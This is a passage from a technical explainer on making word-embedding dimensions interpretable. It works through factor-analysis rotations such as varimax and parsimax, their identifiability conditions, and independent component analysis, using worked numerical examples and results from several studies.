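Σᵢⱼ Wᵢₖ Wⱼₖ Σₗ Wᵢₗ Wⱼₗ = Σₗ (Σᵢ Wᵢₖ Wᵢₗ)(Σⱼ Wⱼₖ Wⱼₗ) = Σₗ ((W'W)ₖₗ)²

The matrix W'W contains the dot products between the columns of W, and the score of column k is the sum of the squared entries in its row k. Because W'W is symmetric, this is also the k-th diagonal entry of (W'W)². The total over all columns is therefore the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (W'W)². Rotating W by Q turns (W'W)² into Q'(W'W)²Q. Since the trace of a product doesn't change when one moves the first factor to the end,

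tr(Q'(W'W)²Q) = tr((W'W)²QQ') = tr((W'W)²)

As an example, take ten words with vectors of length 1. Nine are names of countries and lie at (0.71, 0.71), and the tenth is a job title at (0.71, −0.71). Then W'W = [[5, 4], [4, 5]], and both diagonal entries of its square, which are the columns' scores, equal 5² + 4² = 41. All ten words have the same value in column 1, so that column has no topic. Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees puts the countries on one axis and the job title on the other. The country column then has a score of 81 and the job title column a score of 1, so the total is still 82.

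Both columns are now perfectly clean, even though the second column's score fell as the first's rose. The job title's column scores 1 only because it contains a single word. A column's score rises with the number and length of the word vectors along it, as well as with their coherence.

Zobnin uses the measure to find the best unit-length direction q for a single column. He writes the column's score as (q'W'Wq)², but the correct expression is q'(W'W)²q. The two are equal only if q is an eigenvector of W'W, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. For q = (1, 0)' in the example, the first expression gives 25 and the second gives 41, while for q = (0.71, 0.71)' both give 81. The error does not affect his conclusion, because the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue maximises both expressions.

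Şenel and colleagues repeat the result that rotation can only redistribute interpretability, specifying that it holds for this definition. It does not hold for the distance ratio, which depends only on a column's top words and the intruder, because rotation changes which words are at the top. Zobnin's sum includes every pair of words under any rotation.

The four words from the rotation example, italy (3, 3), france (4, 4), minister (3, −3) and chairman (4, −4), show the difference. Before the rotation, the top two words of column 1 are france and chairman, which are 8 apart. With italy as the intruder, the average distance to them is 4.24, so the ratio is 4.24/8 = 0.53. After the rotation, the top two words are chairman and minister, which are 1.41 apart, and the same intruder gives a ratio of 4.6. Column 2 has the countries at the top both before and after the rotation, and its ratio with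 minister as the intruder is 4.6 both times.

Zobnin's plots don't show the conserved quantity either. He computed the plotted values from the top 50 and bottom 50 words of each component, a selection the proof does not cover. He also suggested comparing his measure with human judgments, which would show whether it tracks readability.

### The middle of the range and the model's use of it

Word intrusion, the distance ratio and the category score all concern the ends of a dimension. If a column's values follow a bell curve, the top five of its 306,491 words contribute only about 0.03% of its sum of squares. Even Zobnin's full sum, which includes every word, would not show whether a value halfway up the scale has a meaning that fits the dimension's name.

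This is a problem when explaining a classifier by the names of its columns. Suppose a column's top words are countries, and a classifier of film reviews gives it a large weight. Most reviews mention few countries, but every word in them has some value in this column, so the column's contribution may come almost entirely from words that were never tested. To check whether the name fits those words too, one could sample words from several points along the column's range and ask judges whether their order matches the name. The problem is smaller if most words have values near zero and one distinct group stands apart, as Musil and Mareček observed in many of their ICA dimensions, because a value near zero then mostly means that the word doesn't belong to the group.

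The tests also involve only the vectors, not the model that uses them. Madsen and colleagues distinguish between explanations that are useful to people and explanations that accurately reflect the model, and word intrusion concerns only the first kind. A network's first layer can compensate for any rotation of its input, so the network can give the same outputs whether or not the columns are readable. To find out whether a model relies on a dimension, one has to change the values in that dimension and see how the model's output changes.

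## How do factor-analysis rotations choose the axes?

Psychologists had trouble interpreting columns of numbers long before word embeddings existed. Factor analysis is their standard method for finding the few traits that lie behind people's answers to many questions. It produces a table with one row per question and one column per supposed trait, or factor. Each entry, called a loading, measures how strongly the answers to a question are related to a factor. Rotating the columns doesn't change how well they fit the data, so the columns that the calculation first produces are arbitrary.

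Park and colleagues explain their method with a questionnaire for engineering students. Three of its six questions ask how well prepared the students feel for solving problems, and three ask how interesting they find engineering. Four rows are enough to see the effect of a rotation:

| Question | Factor 1, before | Factor 2, before | Factor 1, after | Factor 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared for defining the problem | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
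| Prepared for implementing the solution | 0.80 | −0.42 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Finds many engineering topics interesting | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Engineering is fascinating | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.91 |

Before rotation, every question has a high loading on factor 1. After an anticlockwise rotation of about 37 degrees, factor 1 stands for problem solving and factor 2 for interest. Each row and column of loadings now has a few large values and many near zero, a pattern the psychologist Louis Thurstone called simple structure.

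Thurstone developed factor rotation in books published in 1935 and 1947, and he rotated the axes by hand. Rohe and Zeng (2023), in *Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference*, quote his surprise that it met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians". The critics objected that if all rotations fit the data equally well, the data provide no basis for choosing one. Factor rotation became popular anyway, and computers replaced hand rotation after Thurstone's death in 1955.

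### The Crawford-Ferguson criterion

A computer needs a number to minimise. Crawford and Ferguson proposed a whole family of such numbers in 1970, and Park and colleagues apply it to word vectors. Let λᵢⱼ be the value of word i in column j after the rotation, with p words and m columns. The criterion is

f = (1 − κ) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₗ≠ⱼ λᵢⱼ² λᵢₗ² + κ Σⱼ Σᵢ Σₗ≠ᵢ λᵢⱼ² λₗⱼ²

The row term, on the left, takes each word and multiplies its squared values in every pair of columns. It is zero if no word has more than one non-zero value. The column term does the same for every pair of words within a column, so it is low if few words have large values there. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Four choices of κ have names:

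| Rotation | κ | κ for 306,491 words and 300 columns |
|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | 0 | 0 |
| Varimax | 1/p | 0.0000033 |
| Parsimax | (m − 1)/(p + m − 2) | 0.00097 |
| Factor parsimony | 1 | 1 |

(Park and colleagues give 0.0001 for parsimax, but their formula yields almost ten times as much.)

### Why this amounts to maximising fourth powers

An orthogonal rotation doesn't change the length rᵢ of a word vector. Squaring the squared length gives

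rᵢ⁴ = (Σⱼ λᵢⱼ²)² = Σⱼ λᵢⱼ⁴ + Σⱼ Σₗ≠ⱼ λᵢⱼ² λᵢₗ²

The left side is fixed, so when the cross-products that make up the row term fall, the sum of fourth powers rises by the same amount. For a vector of length 1, that sum is 0.5 at (0.71, 0.71) and reaches its maximum of 1 at (1, 0).

The same expansion works for the columns, except that the sum of squares in column j, call it cⱼ, can change. Writing F for the sum of all fourth powers, one gets

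f = constant − F + κ Σⱼ cⱼ²

Minimising f therefore means making F large while keeping Σⱼ cⱼ² small. The cⱼ always add up to the same total, so Σⱼ cⱼ² is smallest when all columns have the same sum of squares. With κ = 1/p, minimising f is the same as maximising F − Σⱼ cⱼ²/p, which is p times the variance of the squared values within each column, summed over the columns. This is why the method, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, is called varimax.

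In the four-word example with italy (3, 3), france (4, 4), minister (3, −3) and chairman (4, −4), the 45-degree turn has these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of fourth powers | 1,348 | 2,696 |
| Row term, without its weight | 1,348 | 0 |
| Column term, without its weight | 3,652 | 2,304 |
| f for quartimax | 1,348 | 0 |
| f for varimax and parsimax (κ = ¼) | 1,924 | 576 |
| f for factor parsimony | 3,652 | 2,304 |

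Each column has a sum of squares of 50 both before and after, so f falls by exactly 1,348 for every κ.

The choice of κ matters when the groups differ in size. The ten words used earlier to test Zobnin's measure are nine countries at (0.71, 0.71) and one job title at (0.71, −0.71). Putting each group on its own axis lowers f for varimax from 9 to 7.2. For factor parsimony it raises f from 45 to 72, because one column now has a sum of squares of 9 and the other has 1. For factor parsimony, f is lowest at the angle where both columns mix the countries and the job title equally.

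This problem grows with the vocabulary. If 306,491 word vectors have length 1, F cannot exceed 306,491, while Σⱼ cⱼ² is at least 313 million. With κ = 1, the rotation mostly evens out the columns. With varimax's κ, κ Σⱼ cⱼ² has a minimum of about 1,000, so the criterion is almost the same as quartimax. With parsimax's κ, the minimum is about 305,000, which is roughly the size of F.

### The gradient projection algorithm

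With 300 columns there are 44,850 angles to choose, and nobody knows a formula for the best ones. Park and colleagues use gradient projection, a procedure by Robert Jennrich, which goes like this:

1. Start with some orthogonal matrix Q and compute WQ and its f.
2. Compute the gradient G, which shows how f would change if each entry of Q rose slightly.
3. Subtract a small multiple of G from Q. This lowers f, but the result is no longer orthogonal.
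4. Replace the result by the nearest orthogonal matrix. To find it, factor the result into UDV', where U and V are orthogonal and D is diagonal, and keep UV'.
5. Repeat until f stops falling.

For an oblique rotation, step 4 instead rescales the rows of Q⁻¹ to length 1.

In the four-word example, suppose the program starts from a turn of 20 degrees, 25 degrees short of the best one. If it works directly with the sum of fourth powers and takes very long steps, it is 5.8 degrees short after one round and 0.06 degrees short after two. But if it starts from the original position, it never moves, because the sum of fourth powers is at its lowest there and the gradient is zero. It is therefore safer to use several random starting points.

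Different starting points can also give equally good solutions that look different. Reordering the columns or flipping their signs doesn't change f, so column 17 of one run may be column 203 of another with all its signs reversed. According to Rohe and Zeng, without assumptions about where the data come from, it is an open question whether the solution is otherwise unique in more than two dimensions.

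### What happened to the word vectors

Park and colleagues took 5.3 million articles from English Wikipedia, with 1.7 billion words of running text, and dropped all words that occurred fewer than 50 times. They trained skip-gram and GloVe on the rest, which gave two tables of 306,491 words and 300 dimensions. Then they rotated each table in eight ways, with the four values of κ and with either orthogonal or oblique axes. These are the distance ratios:

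| Rotation | Skip-gram, orthogonal | Skip-gram, oblique | GloVe, orthogonal | GloVe, oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | 1.479 | 1.385 | 1.248 | 1.225 |
| Varimax | 1.477 | 1.398 | 1.289 | 1.222 |
| Parsimax | 1.596 | 1.386 | 1.261 | 1.174 |
| Factor parsimony | 1.300 | 1.145 | 1.102 | 1.081 |

The unrotated vectors scored 1.258 for skip-gram and 1.095 for GloVe. Parsimax did best on skip-gram and varimax did best on GloVe. Factor parsimony barely improved on the unrotated vectors, and quartimax and varimax were almost level on skip-gram. Both results are consistent with the arithmetic above.

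The oblique scores are harder to explain. Every orthogonal rotation also satisfies the oblique constraint, so the best oblique rotation must have an f at least as low as the best orthogonal one. Yet the oblique ratios were lower throughout. A lower f evidently doesn't guarantee a higher ratio, although the comparison is imperfect because oblique rotation changes the distances used to compute the ratio.

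Park and colleagues also scored sparse codes with 3,000 dimensions, which had ratios between 1.05 and 1.09. These are lower than even the unrotated vectors' ratio, but the ratio tends to be lower with more dimensions, so this is weak evidence against sparse codes.

The word lists are more convincing than the ratio, because a rotation that concentrates vectors on single columns partly raises the ratio by construction. Park and colleagues printed the lists for five dimensions of the skip-gram vectors after orthogonal parsimax. One has the top words "twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet", and another has "paintings, portraits, painting, drawings, painter". A third lists four American states and the city of Philadelphia, a fourth has terms from biology, such as "receptors" and "apoptosis", and the fifth consists of function words such as "that" and "which". Among the five unrotated dimensions,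 only the one about numbers was nearly as coherent. Five of 300 dimensions is a small sample, but Park and colleagues picked them at random.

On the tasks, the skip-gram vectors performed as follows:

| Task | Unrotated | Orthogonal varimax | Oblique varimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (rank correlation) | 0.374 | 0.374 | 0.422 |
| Semantic analogies | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.673 |
| Syntactic analogies | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.624 |
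| Film reviews, good or bad | 0.741 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Type of question | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.932 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| Grouping of three-word phrases | 0.812 | 0.822 | 0.820 |

As expected, orthogonal rotation leaves the similarity and analogy scores unchanged. The classifier scores change only slightly. For question types, the score rises from 0.920 to 0.922, which is one more correct answer on a test set of 500 questions. Quartimax, varimax and factor parsimony have the same scores as each other on all four classification tasks, although their axes differ. The small difference from the unrotated vectors may therefore come from something other than the axes, such as classifier tuning.

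Oblique rotation raised the correlation with human similarity ratings by 0.048, but it also caused about 300 more errors on the 10,675 syntactic analogies, which makes the vectors less useful for work on grammar.

### Both ends of a dimension

The ratios above are for the positive ends of the dimensions. At the negative ends, the average ratio after orthogonal parsimax was 1.499, slightly below the 1.596 at the positive ends but well above the unrotated 1.258. Park and colleagues conclude that both ends are somewhat interpretable.

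The two averages would be similar even if every dimension had just one readable end, because the criterion contains only squares and a coherent group of words is therefore equally likely to end up on the positive or the negative side. Their similarity is not evidence of two topics per dimension. Within a dimension, the ratios at the two ends had a rank correlation of −0.73, so where one end was clear, the other tended not to be. When Park and colleagues scored only the end with the larger values, the average rose to 2.442, though larger values also raise the ratio arithmetically.

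Some dimensions do have two interpretable ends. One has "depends, depend, rely, focused, focuses" at the top and "on, upon, onto, again, until" at the bottom. Another has "years, month, weeks, days, decades" at one end and "many, several, ago, numerous, various" at the other. The words at opposite ends follow each other in a sentence, as in "rely on" or "many years", but are not opposites in meaning. A third dimension has "largest, oldest, longest, biggest, tallest" at one end and "were, hoc, recently, their, had" at the other, and this second group has no common topic.

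Park and colleagues also varied κ in small steps for the oblique rotations of skip-gram. The ratio at the better end stayed near 2.0 for every κ up to 0.0001, then fell to 1.81 at κ = 0.01 and 1.25 at κ = 0.1. The exact value of κ therefore hardly matters as long as it is small.

### When does varimax find real factors?

The critics' objection still stands at this point, because the algorithm returns axes for any table, including a table of random numbers. A search over 44,850 angles may find a tidy arrangement even when the data has no real structure.

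The critics are right in one case, when the factors follow a bell curve. Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that the data then contain no information about the axes. A cloud of points drawn from independent bell curves of equal width is round, so it looks the same from every angle. But James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1860 that the bell curve is the only distribution of independent variables that produces a round cloud. If the factors are independent and follow some other distribution, the cloud has corners or spikes that reveal the axes.

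Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax can find these axes. The core of the argument is short. Suppose each word's true values on the factors are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis K. A candidate axis mixes the factors with weights a₁, a₂, ..., whose squares add up to 1. The average fourth power along this axis is

3 + (K − 3) Σⱼ aⱼ⁴

The sum Σⱼ aⱼ⁴ equals 1 if the axis coincides with one factor, and is smaller for any mixture. With K = 9, the average fourth power is 9 on a pure factor, 6 on an equal mixture of two factors and 3.02 on an equal mixture of 300. So when K is above 3, the axes with the largest average fourth powers are the true factors, apart from their order and signs. If K is 3, as for the bell curve, the average fourth power is the same on every axis. If K is below 3, varimax picks the wrong axes. For example, K is 1 for factors that take only the values 1 and −1,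 like coin flips, but the average fourth power on an equal mixture of two is 2, so varimax prefers the mixture.

Identifying the rotation therefore depends on the kurtosis, K, being above 3. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. So when Thurstone checked a rotated table for the many zeros of simple structure, he was also checking, without knowing it, the condition that makes the rotation identifiable. He also recommended plotting pairs of columns and looking for streaks of points that run outwards from the centre, which the rotation should align with the axes.

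Word embeddings fit these assumptions only loosely. Their entries are small rather than exactly zero, and their topics are not independent, since a word that names a country is unlikely to also name a job. Unequal variances also affect the result. If the vectors are normally distributed but vary more in some directions than in others, the varimax criterion is highest along those directions, so varimax returns the principal components. Rohe and Zeng avoid this by rescaling the principal components to equal length before rotating them. The Σⱼ cⱼ² terms are then the same for every rotation, so quartimax, varimax, parsimax and factor parsimony choose the same axes. Park and colleagues rotated the raw vectors, so their rotations may partly reflect differences in variance.

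Varimax also needs enough words. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han and Zhang, 2022) shows that with k factors, varimax fails if the number of rows (here, words) is small compared with k², and succeeds if it exceeds k² by a factor that grows slowly with the number of rows. It fails because an axis pointed straight at a single word can score higher than a real factor. If each of 300 entries has variance 1, a typical word has a squared length of 300, so an axis pointed at it gets a fourth power of 300² = 90,000 from that word, which may be more than a real factor gets from all the words together. With 306,491 words, a factor scores higher than such an axis if its kurtosis is above roughly 3.3. With 10,000 words, it would need a kurtosis of 12. Recovery is therefore plausible with Park and colleagues' vocabulary, but the theorem does not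 guarantee it, and factors with a kurtosis close to 3 would need more words.

Rohe and Zeng's own examples are encouraging. They applied varimax with ten columns to a table showing which of 22,688 academic journals cite each other, and recovered medicine, molecular biology, psychology, geology and other disciplines. They also built what amounts to a word embedding, with 240,331 words and 50 columns, from 144,136 abstracts that mention factor analysis. They interpreted 32 columns as subject areas, seven as methods and eleven as artefacts or anomalies. The top words in one method column are "olkin, kaiser, meyer, bartlett, sphericity, kmo, rotation, varimax, principal, adequacy", the vocabulary of traditional factor analysis.

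The axes Rohe and Zeng found depended on how many columns they kept. With ten columns for the journals, the leading statistics journals were split between economics and computer engineering, and the *Annals of Probability* was under mathematics. With 50 columns, all of these journals were in a single probability and statistics column, and with 100, that column split into probability and statistics. Each version makes sense, and Rohe and Zeng argue that no single number of columns is correct. A readable set of axes may therefore not be the only reasonable way to divide up a subject.

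### Testing for structure before rotating

Researchers can also check in advance whether the cloud has any preferred directions. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), including Rohe, do this for CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors so that an image lies close to its caption.

The test starts from the rescaled principal components of the vectors, so that a merely elongated cloud doesn't count as structure. It then applies a separate random rotation to each row, which preserves each vector's length but removes any direction that many vectors shared. Zhao and colleagues make many such scrambled copies and compare them with the original on two measures: the average departure of the columns' kurtosis from 3, and the highest varimax value that any rotation can reach. The scrambled copies go through the same search for the best rotation,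 because that search can find apparent structure even in noise. Preserving the lengths also matters, because a few very long vectors can raise the kurtosis in every direction.

For photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, kurtosis and the varimax score were both far higher than for the scrambled copies. As a control, Zhao and colleagues gave CLIP images of pure noise and calculated p-values, the share of scrambled copies that score at least as high as the original. These were 0.62 for kurtosis and 0.81 for varimax. Random vectors not produced by CLIP gave 0.55 and 0.60. The preferred directions therefore come from the content of the photographs, and CLIP does not produce them for every input.

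A positive result applies to the cloud as a whole, so some of the axes may still be noise. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that patterned noise can also produce a positive result. They then rotated the vectors into 50 axes and compared two of them, one picked by hand and one at random, with unrotated components. The hand-picked axis was clearly about butterflies feeding on flowers, while its unrotated counterpart mixed butterflies with rain barrels and room dividers. The best-matching captions for the randomly picked axis were about drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and screwdrivers. The captions for its unrotated counterpart, which included drumsticks, popsicles and bristles, seem about as coherent.

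Stronger evidence comes from deleting axes. In the Waterbirds collection, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land, so a classifier can rely on the background. Zhao and colleagues identified the axes whose captions shared a background but not a species, and set them to zero. CLIP's accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 38.1% to 60.7%, whereas rebuilding the vectors from all 50 axes gave 39.0%. The deleted axes therefore carried the background information that had misled the classifier. How much the rotation contributed is unclear, because Zhao and colleagues did not report results for deleting unrotated components in the same way.

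## What does independent component analysis add to a rotation?

Independent component analysis (ICA) comes from signal processing. Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and ICA estimates the voices from the recordings alone, assuming that they vary independently. For word vectors, the 300 columns correspond to the microphones, the words to moments, and topics such as countries or job titles to the voices. Each signal that ICA recovers is called a component.

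In 2010, Timo Honkela and colleagues applied ICA to tables that record which words occur in which contexts. An earlier comparison by Väyrynen and Honkela, which Musil and Mareček cite, had found that ICA of such a table fits human intuition better than singular value decomposition, the calculation behind principal components. Few researchers tried ICA on trained word vectors before *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, by Hiroaki Yamagiwa, Momose Oyama and Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

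### Centring and whitening

ICA starts by centring and whitening the word vectors. In symbols, the covariance matrix W'W/n of the n centred vectors factors into UD²U'. The columns of U are the principal directions, and D contains the standard deviations along them. The whitened table is

Z = WUD⁻¹

Every column of Z has variance 1 and no two columns are correlated, so Z'Z/n = I.

After whitening, only a rotation is left to find. ICA assumes that W = SB, where S has one column per component and B contains the mixing weights. The columns of S are independent and therefore uncorrelated, and one can scale them to variance 1, so S'S/n = I. Since Z is a linear function of W, it equals SM for some square matrix M. Then

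I = Z'Z/n = M'(S'S/n)M = M'M

so M is orthogonal, which roughly halves the number of unknowns.

Independent component analysis can find components that aren't at right angles in the original space. Whitening first makes their directions perpendicular, so the final rotation can separate topics that would otherwise need an oblique rotation.

Unlike a rotation, ICA changes the distances and cosines between vectors, because only its last step is orthogonal. In experiments by Yamagiwa and colleagues, whitening lowered the average accuracy on analogies from 0.62 to 0.54 and the average correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.48 to 0.45. Whitening also magnifies directions in which the vectors hardly vary. These may contain mostly noise, so some users drop the smallest principal components before whitening.

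### Why a component looks less like a bell curve than a mixture does

Any rotation preserves Z'Z/n = I, so we can't use correlations to find the right one. ICA uses the shape of each column's distribution instead. According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent variables tends towards a bell curve (Gaussian), even if the variables aren't Gaussian. A column that mixes many components should therefore look more Gaussian than a column that contains just one.

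Skewness and kurtosis both measure a distribution's departure from a bell curve. For a column with mean 0 and variance 1, kurtosis is the average fourth power of its entries (3 for a bell curve) and skewness is their average cube. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and positive if the long tail is on the right.

Suppose 1% of all words belong to a topic. If we scale membership to mean 0 and variance 1, words in the topic have the value 9.95 and all others have −0.10, which gives a skewness of 9.8 and a kurtosis of 98. An equal mixture of 300 such topics has a skewness of 0.57 and a kurtosis of 3.3, close to a bell curve's values of 0 and 3. When Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA to published English word vectors, the columns had a median skewness of 1.84 and a median kurtosis of about 33, so the typical column was far from a bell curve.

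Like varimax, ICA can't determine the rotation if the data follow a bell curve in every direction. If only some of the components are bell-shaped, ICA can still find the others. But it returns as many columns as the user asks for, so the remaining columns contain arbitrary mixtures of the bell-shaped components.

Musil and Mareček's results suggest that this happens with word vectors. For each word, they noted the component with the largest absolute value. In about 361 of their 512 components, over 70% of the words that had their largest value there lay at one end. In about 161, these words were few and scattered over both ends. (The figures are rough averages over several runs and add up to slightly more than 512.) They suspect that the scattered components are mostly noise. In support of this, GPT-3.5 found intruders more often at ends where many words had their largest value, with a correlation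 of 0.65.

### How FastICA finds the rotation

The usual program is FastICA, which Aapo Hyvärinen published in 1999. It starts from random axes and improves them in rounds. Let r be the direction of one axis and y = z·r the value of a whitened word vector z on it. In the simplest version, FastICA replaces r by

average of (y³z) − 3r

and rescales the result to length 1. To see why this works, suppose that the axis mixes independent components with weights a₁, a₂, ..., and that each component has kurtosis K. The formula then turns each weight aⱼ into (K − 3)aⱼ³, and cubing shrinks small weights much more than large ones. An axis with the weights (0.8, 0.6) is 37 degrees away from a pure component. The ratio of its weights goes from 0.75 to 0.42, then to 0.075 and 0.0004, so after three rounds it is only 0.02 degrees away.

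Several axes could converge to the same component, so after each round FastICA replaces the axes with the nearest orthogonal matrix, as gradient projection does for varimax. If K is below 3, multiplying by K − 3 only flips all the signs, so FastICA can also recover factors that behave like coin flips. The varimax criterion, by contrast, is higher for a mixture of such factors.

Fourth powers give outliers a lot of influence, so FastICA often uses a function that grows more slowly. Yamagiwa and colleagues used log cosh y, which is close to |y| − 0.69 for large y. Its average is 0.375 for a bell curve and about 0.10 for the topic with 1% of the words. FastICA maximises the squared difference between this average and 0.375.

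The order and signs of the columns are arbitrary. Yamagiwa and colleagues flipped the sign of each column with negative skewness, which puts the long tail, and usually the readable topic, among the highest values. The components also differ slightly between runs because the starting axes are random. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) studies how reliably the same components reappear.

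### Varimax on whitened data is a form of ICA

On whitened data, varimax and the rest of the Crawford-Ferguson family maximise F, the sum of the fourth powers of all the entries, because the columns' sums of squares stay equal under rotation. Since the columns have mean 0 and variance 1, F/n is the sum of their kurtoses. Varimax therefore finds the rotation with the highest total kurtosis, which makes it a form of ICA that uses the fourth power instead of log cosh.

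This is why Rohe and Zeng's proof needs assumptions like those of ICA. The equivalence doesn't hold for raw vectors, such as those Park and colleagues rotated.

### Experiments on skip-gram vectors

Yamagiwa and colleagues trained 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors on text8, which contains 17 million words of English text. They drew 100,000 words at random in proportion to their frequency, then added other common words until they had 30,000 distinct words. The table had 115,058 rows. Frequent words appeared in many rows, so they had more influence on the axes.

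One ICA axis has the top words "dishes, meat, noodles" and another has "cars, car, ferrari". "Ferrari" also has a high value on an axis for Italian things, so Yamagiwa and colleagues describe its meaning as [cars] + [italian]. They describe "sushi" as [japanese] + [dishes] and "kurosawa" as [film] + [japanese]. The researchers picked the words for their main figure by looking for high values on two of five chosen axes, so the figure shows that such words exist but not that they are typical.

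Musil and Mareček find words that combine two meanings by multiplying each word's values on two components. In vectors trained on fiction, one component has high values for sounds, such as "rumble" and "roar", and another has high values for animals. The words with the highest products include "growl", "barking" and "purr". Multiplying a clothing component by an army component gives "fatigues", "uniforms" and "regimental". They chose these pairs of components by hand.

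Yamagiwa and colleagues compared four rotations of the same whitened vectors. One, ZCA, stays as close as possible to the original axes, so it shows the effect of whitening without a search for better axes. Besides the distance ratio, they measured how much information a few components retain. For each word, they kept the k components with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. They counted an analogy as solved if the right word was among the ten nearest words.

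| | ZCA | PCA | Varimax | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.57 |
| Analogies, k = 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Analogies, k = 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Analogies, k = 100 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Analogies, k = 300 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Word similarity, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Word similarity, k = 10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
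| Word similarity, k = 100 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Word similarity, k = 300 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With all 300 components, the four versions perform equally well because they differ only by a rotation. ZCA's distance ratio is 1.04, about the same as the roughly 1.03 that random numbers give in a table of this size. Principal components (PCA) score only a little higher. In Musil and Mareček's intruder test, GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with principal components than with the original dimensions, finding 274 intruders compared with 292.

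ICA vectors reduced to each word's ten largest components solve 37% of the analogies, compared with 54% for the full vectors. They do best on geography. For matching countries with nationality adjectives, accuracy is 90% with ten components and 99% with all of them. Accuracy drops from 40% to 17% for past tenses, and from 13% to 2% for turning adjectives into adverbs. A word's largest components therefore seem to encode its topic more than its grammar.

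The comparison slightly favours ICA, because Yamagiwa and colleagues used ICA's results on these same analogy and similarity tasks to choose how strongly to weight frequent words.

### Why did varimax do worse than ICA?

Yamagiwa and colleagues state in their appendix that they applied varimax to the whitened matrix Z. The last two columns of the table therefore compare two forms of ICA, so a difference between rotation and ICA can't explain the gap between 1.26 and 1.57. Quartimax, parsimax and factor parsimony also scored 1.26, as expected from the equivalence.

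Part of the gap may come from how the columns' signs were set. The paper describes flipping ICA's columns to make their skewness positive, but mentions no such step for varimax. If varimax had found the same axes with random signs, about half of its top words would have come from the unreadable ends. Its average ratio would then be about 1.3, given 1.57 at the readable ends and 1.04 at the others. Park and colleagues' ratio also rose sharply when they scored only the end with the larger values.

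But signs can't explain the analogy scores, because Yamagiwa and colleagues chose the k largest components by absolute value. With ten components, varimax solved 18% of the analogies and ICA solved 37%, so the axes themselves must have been different.

Outliers are a plausible reason. If an axis points straight at one word, that word counts as much under varimax as 30,000 typical words on a bell-shaped axis, but only as much as 44 such words under log cosh. According to Han and Zhang's result, varimax avoids such axes only if the number of rows exceeds the square of the number of factors, which is 90,000 here. The table had 115,058 rows but only 30,000 different words, so varimax may well have pointed some axes at individual words.

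The search may also have stopped too early. ICA's distance ratio was 1.42 after 100 rounds, 1.47 after 200, 1.52 after 1,000 and 1.55 after 10,000. It converged far more slowly than in the example with two components, presumably because the components of real word vectors are not fully independent. If varimax ran for fewer rounds than it needed, its score would also have been lower.

One can also use ICA's rotation without dividing by the standard deviations. If R is the rotation that ICA finds on Z, the product UR is orthogonal, so WUR preserves all distances between words and all cosines between the centred vectors. However, WUR = SR'DR, so its columns are mixtures of the independent components unless all the standard deviations in D are equal.

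Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested this version. With ten components per word, it solved 41% of the analogies, compared with 29% for parsimax on the unwhitened vectors, the best rotation from the Crawford-Ferguson family. Both solved 62% with all 300 components. So ICA can preserve the original cosines and still have an advantage in this test, though its rotation depends on whitening because FastICA finds R on the whitened vectors.

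### How independent are the components?

Nobody knows the true components of a word embedding, so we can't check directly whether ICA has recovered them, but we can check this in simulated data. *PathFinder* (Zheng, Smith and colleagues, 2026) combines brain-imaging tables by factoring them into products of two matrices, which leaves the rotation undetermined, as in word2vec. In one simulation, the resulting factors rebuilt the data well, but they matched the factors used to generate it only after an ICA rotation.

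Word vectors are a harder case because topics overlap. A word about beer is more likely than a word about astronomy to be related to food. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured this overlap for 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors. Whitening makes the ordinary correlation between any two columns zero, so they averaged Sᵢ²Sⱼ² over all words, where Sᵢ and Sⱼ are a word's values in the two columns. Since each column has variance 1, this average is 1 if the columns are independent. It is higher if words with extreme values in one column tend to have extreme values in the other.

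The average was 1.93 for a component about dishes and one about beer, and 0.99 for the dishes component and one with the words "statesman", "astronomer" and "philosopher". It was 2.32 for a component about DNA and one about acids. "Ribose", "deoxyribose" and other biochemical terms contributed most to this value because they belong to both topics.

To test whether strongly dependent components are related in meaning, Oyama and colleagues took the top five words of each of 100 components and asked the language model GPT-4o mini which of two other components was more closely related. One was the component with the strongest dependence on the first, and the other came from the 30% with the weakest. GPT-4o mini chose the strongly dependent one in 69% of cases and the other in 27%. When they replaced the most dependent component with the fifth most dependent, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%.

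In a separate experiment that did not rely on a language model's judgment, Oyama and colleagues merged the 300 columns into ten by averaging groups of dependent components. The merged columns had a correlation of 0.18 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.12 when the groups were random.

These results mean that ICA's assumption of independent components is false for word vectors, so the columns are not guaranteed to be the true components. They are the most independent columns that FastICA could find. The remaining dependence can be used to map the topics. When Oyama and colleagues linked the most dependent components into a tree, "spacecraft", "aircraft" and "ship" were neighbours, as were "license", "windows" and "cpu".

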